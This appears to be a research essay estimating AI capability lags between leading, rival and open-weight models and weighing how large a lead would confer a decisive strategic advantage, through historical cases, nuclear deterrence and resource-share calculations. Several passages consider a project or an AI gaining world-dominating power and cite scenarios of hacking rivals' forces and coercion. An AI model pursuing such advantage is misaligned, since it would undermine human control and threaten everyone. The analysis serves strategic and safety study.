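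The oldest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is also the longest. In 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken around 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. A year later, Epoch AI used its index to estimate an average lag of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was seven points on the index. The lag varied a great deal and occasionally vanished. An open model took 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

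For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of eight points. We can't conclude much from the rise from 3.5 months to four, because Epoch calculated the two figures differently. The earlier calculation averaged the lag over levels of the index, so the long wait for an open model to match GPT-4 affected only a small part of the range. The later one averaged over days. Both used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 was six months.

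A gap of seven or eight points equals 10 to 12 months of progress at the pace before April 2024, and about six months at the pace since. Those figures are close to the one-year lag that Epoch reported in 2024 and the six-month lag on its strict test. So open-weight developers probably sped up at about the same time as the leaders in 2024, which shortened their lag in months. The match is rough, because the interval around the seven-point gap runs from 0 to 14 and Epoch used different measures for its one-year estimate.

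It is also a weak guide to a speed-up that comes from AI doing the research. In 2024 people still did most of the work, and new methods spread quickly. DeepSeek released R1 less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1, and R1 scored within three points of o1 on Epoch's index. Rivals would probably find a private workforce of AI researchers much harder to copy.

The lag has not clearly shrunk since then. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that it has been roughly three to seven months on Epoch's index since R1 came out in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

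#### Cyber capabilities

Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models from the first nine months of 2025 lagged behind the frontier by six to ten months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, lagged by four to seven months.

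The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The longer one comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One is a corporate network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

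AISI also cautioned that these lags might not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not say how soon open models would match them. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber than the strongest closed American models. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on cyber tests. This is longer than AISI's figure for narrow tasks, which would fit with closed models moving further ahead in April, but Epoch uses different tests, so the two figures don't show that the lag grew.

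#### Time at the top

The lead over the closest rival has been much shorter. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for roughly a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

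A near-doubling in the pace of progress is far too small to explain the fall from a year to seven weeks. Much of the change probably comes from stronger competition and more frequent releases. A model's time at the top also differs from its developer's lead time, because the developer keeps its lead when its own next model takes first place.

#### What the measured lags leave out

These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, whereas lead time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. The two are equal when both developers follow the same curve, but they can differ greatly after the leader speeds up. In the table of three outcomes, a follower that never speeds up has a lag of 11 months after a year, but it would need 66 months to reach the leader's level. For the first six months, the lag is six months whether the follower is about to speed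 up or never will, so a stable lag in published data does not prove that the follower will catch up.

The data also cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. It adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Both suggest that the true lag is longer than four months. If the leaders withhold each new model for two months and the followers release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months is really six. The hidden part could grow if a developer's best system was doing its research, since the developer would most want to keep that system private.

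Interconnects raises a different problem. Epoch and CAISI run coding tests in simple standard setups, but people use these models inside specialised coding tools such as Claude Code, and developers train the models to work that way. The published gap may therefore differ from the gap users experience.

### Today's lead in doublings

Converting a lag to doublings requires a doubling time for the same quantity. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives both figures for cyberattacks. The open model GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months, and the best models' 50% time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the leaders were one doubling ahead, with a time horizon twice as long.

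Resources can matter as much as time. In the same source, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers gave it a larger computing budget on the tasks it had failed. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress. Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second try, and a leader can also use more compute. But a follower that uses a lot of compute on each task might do as well as a leader that is a full doubling ahead but uses less.

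The next table uses two doubling times from earlier as stand-ins for that of general capability: four months for METR's time horizon, on Kokotajlo's estimate, and 3.3 months for effective compute. In each range, the smaller number comes from the four-month doubling time.

| Comparison | Lag | Lead in doublings | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model and the one that replaces it on Epoch's index (median) | 7 weeks | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
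| Closed and open models on Epoch's index, lenient test | 4 months | 1 to 1.2 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Closed and open models on Epoch's index, strict test | 6 months | 1.5 to 1.8 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Closed and open models on AISI's cyber tests, longest lag | 7 months | 1.75 to 2.1 | 3.4 to 4.4 |

Going by released models, the best closed model is therefore between one and two doublings ahead of the open ones and about half a doubling ahead of its closest rival. The lead over open models was similar when GPT-4 was new. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months on its original trend, so the 14 months that open developers needed to match GPT-4 amounted to two doublings. Both the lag and the doubling time have shortened since then.

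To be 64 times as capable as open models four months behind, the leader would have to double its capability every 20 days. To have the same advantage over a rival only seven weeks behind, it would have to double its capability about every eight days. In both cases, the leader would have to keep up that pace for the whole lag, while the follower had not yet sped up in the same way.

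## Thresholds proposed as a length of time

Going by released models, the leading developer is about seven weeks ahead of its closest rival and four to seven months ahead of the open-weight developers. Several writers have estimated that a lead would have to last years to decide a contest between countries. They start from a historical case in which a technological lead of known length won a war, or could have won one, and then work out how much shorter the lead could be if progress were faster.

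### Thirty years of ordinary progress

Kokotajlo set out the argument most fully in his 2019 post on soft takeoff. He started from a slogan he attributed to Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. His first premise is that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His second is that the lead needed for conquest shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress is 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is enough, and if it is 100 times as fast, 0.3 years (less than four months) is enough. He concluded that even a soft takeoff had at least a 30% chance of giving one project, or one AI, the ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

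In 2021 he corrected his argument, noting that a general speed-up also shortens the lead itself. This correction affects the chance that any project gains a 30-year lead, but it does not change the threshold.

To compare countries across time, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player's expected score depends on the difference d between the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

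A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, or a chance of about 91% if there are no draws. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance of winning. He put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. These numbers are only guesses, because chess ratings are based on thousands of games and a war can't be replayed.

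His evidence came largely from ships and aircraft. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860 and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he meant that a single ship of the new type could defeat all the old ones together. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only the supply of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He also cited colonialism, in which small, advanced countries repeatedly beat much larger empires. He thought any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

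The ships and aircraft show how quickly a weapon can lose its value, but not that a country with the newer weapon could conquer the world. An advantage in ship design was also hard to keep. One reader recalled that when the new type appeared, every country with enough industry switched to it and the arms race started over. The colonial cases are more relevant to conquest, but the gap there was often much wider than 30 years.

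### Scaling the lead down

Under the second premise, the size of a lead is the lead time multiplied by the speed-up, expressed in years of ordinary progress. The table gives this figure for different leads.

| Speed of progress, as a multiple of the old pace | Lead that equals 30 years | Worth of a six-month lead | Worth of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years | 1.3 years |
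| 20 | 18 months | 10 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 6 months | 30 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 3.6 months | 50 years | 13 years |
| 225 | 7 weeks | 112 years | 30 years |

Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace, but his own factors give 5 to 50. His figure is half of the 30 to 300 years that a three-year lead would give. The error matters at the slower end of his range, where progress is 10 times the old pace. If a would-be conqueror starts 300 points below the rest of the world, as he guessed the Axis did, and 30 years of progress would put it 400 points above, each year is worth about 23 points. Fifteen years of progress then gives it a 57% chance of winning, while five gives it only 26%. At 100 times the old pace, the conqueror wins almost certainly on either figure.

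The 30-year lead looks modest when converted to doublings of the economy. If output doubles every 19 to 23 years, 30 years is about one and a half doublings, and the later economy is two and a half to three times as large as the earlier one, far below a ratio of 64. The figure of one and a half doublings does not carry over to AI, because the best closed models are already between one and two doublings ahead of the open ones on measures such as the time horizon, and no AI company can conquer anybody. In 30 years a country also gets better steel, engines, radios, training and factories, and a lead on one measure of AI need not bring any of these.

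Christiano's slogan covers the whole economy, so Kokotajlo was justified in scaling everything at once. The result depends on how fast physical production can grow. If robots and factories doubled once a year, which Davidson and Hadshar think current physical technology allows, the economy would grow about 20 times as fast as it has recently, and a lead of about 18 months would be equivalent to 30 years at the recent rate.

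The threshold also depends on who holds the lead. Kokotajlo's historical cases are great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. A reader objected that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year has only about a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources, so it would need about 17 doublings to equal the world, more than a 30-year lead in technology would provide. Kokotajlo accepted that smaller players need a longer lead. He thought that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. On that guess, a very small country needs a lead of between 50 and 100 years, or six months to ten years if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast.

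Another reader noted that Kokotajlo used an argument about countries to draw a conclusion about companies. A company with secrets 30 years ahead of its time is in a different position from a country whose army, factories and schools are all 30 years ahead.

### Three tests of the 30-year premise

#### Germany in 1910

Critics of the 2019 post disputed Kokotajlo's favourite example. One argued that if all of Germany in 1939 had been moved to 1910, its army would soon have had to stop. Germany lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to finish conquering western Europe, and it relied on imports, including goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941 and that Tsarist Russia could not have matched. The industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality either. The critic expected Europe to fall as fast as the tanks could reach it, but expected them to run out of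 petrol on the way.

Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, and could have reorganised its industry in a year or two. When the critic persisted about reserves, Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong and called himself an armchair general. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else has nobody to buy the supplies for a modern army from. An AI developer far ahead of the world might have the same difficulty with chips, power equipment and precision machinery, at least until it could make them itself.

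#### Iraq in 1991

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series, attributes the US-led coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and night sights. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition had at most about as many troops, tanks and guns. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five soldiers for each dug-in defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

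He thought that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because he expected AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, more than ten times the old pace. At ten times the old pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years. For a one-year lead to be as decisive, progress would have to be 20 to 30 times faster.

The war shows that a gap of this length can decide a battle between armies of similar size, but not that the winner could have ruled the loser, because the coalition stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait. When American forces did invade in 2003, they took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought insurgents for years. The 100 hours also followed more than five weeks of bombing, with weapons that the United States had spent a decade or more buying and training with. A country that made 20 years of military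 progress in one year would have the designs, but it would still have to produce the weapons and teach people, or machines, to use them.

Aschenbrenner also gave a much shorter threshold. He thought that if AI improves very quickly, a lead of "mere months" might be decisive, since it could separate systems at roughly human level from systems far above it. He pictured the leading side hacking the rival's forces to shut them down, threatening the rival's leaders with small swarms of drones, and using new biological weapons. This argument does not rely on the Gulf War, and there is no historical case to check it against.

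#### Afghanistan

The critic who doubted the German example offered Afghanistan as a close approximation of a 30-year gap. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war against the Soviet Union that ended in 1989. The gap was therefore about 12 years plus the age of the designs at the start, and over 30 years by the time the Americans left in 2021. The United States removed the Taliban from power within weeks but lost the war two decades later.

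Kokotajlo agreed about the facts but was unsure what they implied about AI. The United States had limited aims and never used most of its strength, so the case is weak evidence about a conqueror that would stop at nothing. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make occupation easier, because a dictator could police a whole population with obedient robots. If he is right, the Afghan case depends on a shortage of willing soldiers, which future conquerors may not face. But it shows that being able to win every battle and being able to dominate are separate thresholds, and that a 30-year lead can be too short to reach the second.

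### The atomic monopoly

Christiano has suggested a much shorter threshold for nuclear weapons. In an online discussion, he guessed that a four-year lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage and that a two-year lead would not. He thought no other technology came close to this, and he asked people who knew the history to correct him.

Measuring a lead in economic doublings understates the advantage of having the atomic bomb first. Christiano used a doubling time of 20 years for the economy of the period, so a four-year lead is 0.2 doublings, or a capability ratio of 1.15, and a two-year lead is 0.1 doublings, or 1.07. The difference between 7% and 15% seems too small to decide who rules the world. The atomic bomb mattered because of a jump in physics. According to a reader in the same discussion, even the weakest nuclear explosive holds about a thousand times as much energy as the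 best chemical one. That is ten doublings, all of which came at once in July 1945. Extrapolating growth in output, or in the power of ordinary bombs, would not have predicted them.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted slightly longer than Christiano's four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. There are two competing explanations of why the United States did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union.

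One explanation is that the United States lacked the means. Readers who disputed Christiano's view put the American stockpile of 1948 at fewer than 100 bombs or at barely a dozen, most of them unusable. The bombers that would have carried them were slow, and the Soviet Union was acquiring jet fighters that could shoot them down. The Soviet army could have invaded western Europe in reply, and American planners did not know where parts of the Soviet weapons programme were. One reader thought the advantage would have become decisive after ten years instead of four.

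Another explanation is that the United States had the means, or could easily have acquired them, and chose restraint. Christiano thought the country could probably have prevented the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons. A reader agreed, arguing that the stockpile was small only because the government had decided not to exploit its lead. The reader thought that, with wartime production, a dozen bombs aimed at capitals and arms factories might have forced any country to give in. The mathematician John von Neumann, who began advising the RAND Corporation in 1948, urged an early attack on the Soviet Union. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the usual reasons for restraint in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack, and they did not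 want another war or to be seen as the aggressor.

Even if a threat had succeeded in 1947, the United States would have had to permanently prevent Britain, China, India and every later country from building the bomb. A reader doubted that its intelligence services could do this, noting that in 1968 they still thought Israel might start a weapons programme in the next several years, when Israel had already built a bomb.

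American planners also misjudged how long their lead would last. According to one reader, some expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to catch up. A leader who expects a long monopoly has little reason to hurry, and can lose the chance to act before noticing it. AI developers know even less about their rivals' unreleased systems than those planners knew about the Soviet program.

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Bostrom separated having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that an option nobody would ever take hardly counts, so his definition requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. He extends the period of possible American advantage to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union needed bombers as well as bombs.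 Senior military officers favoured a preventive war then, but President Eisenhower objected that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The United States may therefore have had a decisive advantage for close to a decade by Bostrom's definition, but probably never had one by Pimpale's.

I think both explanations are partly right for 1945 to 1949, because the arsenal was small and the government was not trying hard to enlarge it.

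The case also suggests comparing a lead with the time needed to build weapons in quantity. Four years as the only country with the bomb was short compared with the time needed to build a few hundred bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. One reader thought this made nuclear weapons a poor analogy for AI, since a developer can copy finished software at once. But any drones, missiles or sensors the software designs still have to be manufactured.

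American nuclear superiority outlasted the monopoly, and writers still disagree about whether it gave the United States leverage. Those who think it did cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, among other confrontations. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reviews these cases using declassified records and rejects that reading. It argues that preventing an attack and extracting concessions require different capabilities and different degrees of resolve, so an arsenal that can prevent an attack may be useless for extracting concessions.

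### The objection from nuclear deterrence

None of the losers in these cases could destroy the winner. A country with nuclear weapons might be able to, however far behind it is in everything else. According to a commentary from the research institute LawAI, the winner of the race will not rule the world if very advanced AI does not disrupt nuclear deterrence. If AI does disrupt deterrence, the commentary argues, it will gravely threaten international security whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back.

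Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani defend the first possibility. Deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. They argue that as long as a country keeps that ability, a rival cannot force it to give up anything it cares about enough. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success in coercing it. A 1,000-fold advantage is about ten doublings, more than the six that a six-month lead would give if capability doubled every month.

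To disarm such a country, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly everything at once. Submarines are the hardest to find because radar hardly works through seawater and the ocean is noisy, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Launchers on trucks are easier to find, and AI could search satellite images for them much faster than people can. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or attack the satellites. Winter-Levy stressed that many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so the defender does not have to catch up in AI to stay safe.

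Destroying the enemy's command system may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically. An attacker also cannot rehearse, because a test against the real submarines or computer networks might look like the start of a war.

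Nuclear strategists disagree about how close to perfect the attack has to be. 80,000 Hours' summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), argues that after a 95% effective attack, the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still do vast damage. Most academics share this view. American policy has long leaned towards limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An AI lead that raised an attack's success rate from 50% to 95% would change almost nothing on the academic view, but on the other view it might make threats believable.

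Deterrence also exposes a weakness in the Elo comparison, because Elo ratings predict who would win but not how much damage the winner would suffer. Russia could be rated several hundred points below the United States and still be safe from it. One of Kokotajlo's critics suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union both had a decisive strategic advantage at the same time, because each could have wiped out the other. By Bostrom's definition neither had one, since neither could dominate the world.

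Winter-Levy offered a threshold in time, although it has no fixed length. He compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened countries adapt. If the advantage arrives first, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Such windows may have opened before. He cited research suggesting that between the 1960s and the 1980s the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and that the American navy was better at tracking them than most people realise, though never good enough for a disarming attack.

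How soon a rival reacts depends partly on how visible the advantage is. A country that filled the ocean with sensors would do so in plain view, but one that used AI to better analyze intelligence it already collected might give no sign of it, in which case its rival would start adapting late or not at all. Winter-Levy expected the attacker to be slow as well, because armed forces need time to test a new capability and change their plans, and political leaders would hesitate to risk the country on it.

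### A gap large enough to break deterrence

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a couple of years would defeat even nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that the leader could get around deterrence without a perfect attack, by taking what it wants in steps so small that no single one is worth a nuclear war.

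Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that deterrence has lasted because breaking it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country that relies on missiles to retaliate can always outbuild its rival's defences. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leader's costs would fall and the follower's would not. If an interceptor then cost $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

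The leader could then take on projects that used to be out of reach. Radar satellites might detect moving submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones could follow them. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

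Cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will make military hardware about ten times cheaper. That would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up 49% to 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. To reach a tenth, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall three- to fivefold. Pimpale argues that much of this cost is also paperwork and engineering. For example, a device that satellites use to determine which way they are pointing can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand.

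Current defences are far from the goal. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each warhead and their misses were independent, about 4% of warheads would get through. It would need 800 interceptors to do this against the 200 warheads of one surviving submarine, and about eight warheads would still arrive.

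Pimpale gives no figure for how large the AI lead must be. He writes that some of the technologies would need a very large lead and others only a small one, and that the relative lead matters more than the absolute level of AI. He estimates that the leader would take two to five years to build what it needs after gaining a sufficient lead. He puts the present American lead over China at seven months.

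Seven months is too short on those figures. A follower that kept pace would reach the AI the leader started with when the leader still had at least 17 months of building left. The follower could spend that time on decoys, more submarines or its own interceptors. For the plan to work, the lead would have to grow to several years or the follower would have to miss what was happening. Pimpale thinks the lead might grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. He also expects the follower to fight back early, and estimates that sabotage through several kinds of cyberattack could together delay the leader by several months, which could use up most of a seven-month lead.

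AI may also help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the view of the strategist Edward Geist, who expects AI to make military deception more effective, so that deterrence would hold. There is little public evidence on whether AI helps finding or hiding more. Until there is, claims that a lead of some number of months or years would be enough to defeat a nuclear power depend on guesses about submarines and decoys at least as much as on forecasts of AI.

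### Company policies that depend on a lead

AI developers have begun to refer to leads over competitors in their own safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

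Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore commits to its strictest recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

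Anthropic has not said how many months, or what capability ratio, would make a lead significant. The lead would only need to be longer than the pause, so it could be far from decisive. Aschenbrenner thought that a developer might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, and that a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. A developer seven weeks ahead that stopped for six months would end up well behind a rival that kept its pace. By that test, none of the leads over the closest rival since GPT-4 would have been significant.

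The policy is much more exact about the speed of progress. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, and Anthropic explains what that means. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate makes it grow 81-fold, because two years of normal growth happen in one. A six-month lead is then a threefold advantage in effective compute at the normal rate and a ninefold advantage at the doubled rate. A developer that judged its lead by this ratio would therefore find it more significant at the faster pace, while one that judged it in months would see no difference.

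## Thresholds proposed as a multiple or a share of resources

A threshold in years takes no account of how large the leader is to begin with. Kokotajlo accepted that a small country needs a longer lead than a great power, and the size of the difference follows from a short calculation. If an actor holds a share s of some resource, everyone else together holds 1 − s. To match them, the actor has to multiply its own holding by (1 − s)/s, which takes this many doublings:

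doublings needed = log2((1 − s)/s)

### Starting share and doubling time

Dividing the lead time by the number of doublings needed to reach a threshold gives the longest doubling time that would let the leader reach it within that lead. The table shows the results for a six-month lead and for a seven-week lead, which is the typical lead over the closest rival among released models.

| Starting share | Multiple needed | Doublings needed | Longest doubling time, six-month lead | Longest doubling time, seven-week lead |
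|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 31 days |
| 5% | 19 | 4.2 | 1.4 months | 12 days |
| 1% | 99 | 6.6 | 28 days | 7 days |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 13.3 | 14 days | 4 days |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 16.6 | 11 days | 3 days |

The United States, with about a quarter of world output, is in the top row, and a project that spends $1 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion is in the bottom row.

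These figures assume that the leader keeps up its pace for the whole lead and that the rest of the world's resources don't grow during that time. If those resources grow at half the leader's pace, the leader has to double its own twice as fast, every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8 in the top row.

The formula also gives the share of resources an actor needs to match everyone else combined with a given advantage. With a 64-fold advantage, it needs 1.5% of the resources. A six-month lead multiplies the time horizon METR measures by 4.1, and with an advantage of that size the actor needs about 20%. But a time horizon is not a resource, and a country whose AI can do tasks four times as long does not therefore have four times as many factories.

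### How much of the world is enough

Christiano's 2014 estimate of a 10,000-fold productivity gain for a billion-dollar team was lower than the formula gives. That gain is 13.3 doublings, and the team would need one roughly ten times larger to match the rest of the world. His remark about a modest fraction of world output was a reply to a reader of Katja Grace's post who thought that even 10,000-fold was too high a requirement.

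The reader argued that a project does not need half of the world economy if it can control a small, well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Governments spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. A billion-dollar team would need to grow 2,500-fold to match that, which takes 11.3 doublings instead of 16.6. With a six-month lead, it would have to double every 16 days instead of every 11. The smaller target saves 5.3 doublings for an actor of any size. That is a large saving for a country with a quarter of the world's output, but not nearly enough for a small company.

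But a project with an army's budget would not necessarily have the army's strength. The reader had suggested that a project could steal wealth faster than the world created it. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought it much more likely that others would confiscate a rich company's assets by force than that the company could start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

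He thought a more realistic route was for the actor's resources to suddenly become more important. If AI research quickly went from being a small part of the economy to being most of what mattered, a company's share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01% to 90%. This is a 90,000-fold gain relative to everyone else, or 16.5 doublings, without the company building anything. But revaluation cannot raise the company's share of the total above its share of the resource that became valuable, so to reach 90% it must already own at least 90% of that resource. A company with a tenth of the world's AI research capacity would end up with at most a tenth of the total, and would still need a ninefold gain to match all its competitors combined.

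Christiano thought such an abrupt change was fairly unlikely. It would have to surprise investors, because if they saw it coming, they would buy their own share of the resource beforehand and bid up its price.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson examined whether the country that leads in AI could dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He expected growth to accelerate once AI had automated both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. (He noted that most economists do not expect AI to speed growth up this much.)

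He illustrated this with a hyperbolic curve on which a country's growth depends on its own size:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. A country that starts larger grows faster, so the ratio between two countries keeps widening. Let R0 be the ratio at the start, R the ratio later, and G the factor by which the larger country has grown in the meantime. The equation then simplifies to:

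R − 1 = G × (R0 − 1)

If one country starts with 1.5 times the output of another, then by the time it has grown tenfold it has six times the other's output, even though neither country has made any special effort to pull ahead.

Davidson gave an example in which a country that is 50% larger than a rival is 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, he wrote, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. That is correct only if output doubles every two years for the whole 14 years. On his hyperbolic curve, growth is still accelerating, and when the leader's next doubling takes two years, it is 4.5 times as large as the rival. It produces 99% of their combined output only when its next doubling takes less than four weeks. He thought output might eventually double in weeks, so the correction doesn't refute his argument, but growth has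 to become much faster than his example suggests.

#### More than half, once others trade

A country that trades grows on its partners' resources as well as its own. If the United States has 25% of world output and everybody gets the new AI at the same time, the countries producing the other 75% can trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson doubted that the United States could prevent this by demanding very favourable terms of trade, because without trade its share would fall towards zero. He concluded that a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

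Just over half of resources is enough in principle, but the gap then widens very slowly. The table applies the formula to a bloc competing with the rest of the world.

| Bloc's starting share of world output | Growth before it is 10 times as large as the rest | Growth before it has 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 220-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 60% | 18-fold | 196-fold |
| 72% | 5.4-fold | 59-fold |

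The 72% comes from Davidson's historical comparison. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The same increase would give China, which now has about 20%, two thirds of the total. Britain's rise took four centuries. To grow eightfold during a six-month lead, a country would have to double its output every two months.

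A coalition of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would have 50.5% of world output on Davidson's figures. By the formula, it would have to grow almost 450-fold to become ten times as large as the rest of the world. Over such a long expansion, a small advantage for the other side, such as faster copying, could easily reverse the result.

#### Foreign suppliers

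No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on work by companies in many countries. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what its suppliers know. Davidson imagined a sudden break that cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could threaten such a break to win a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead. He thought a gradual separation was more plausible.

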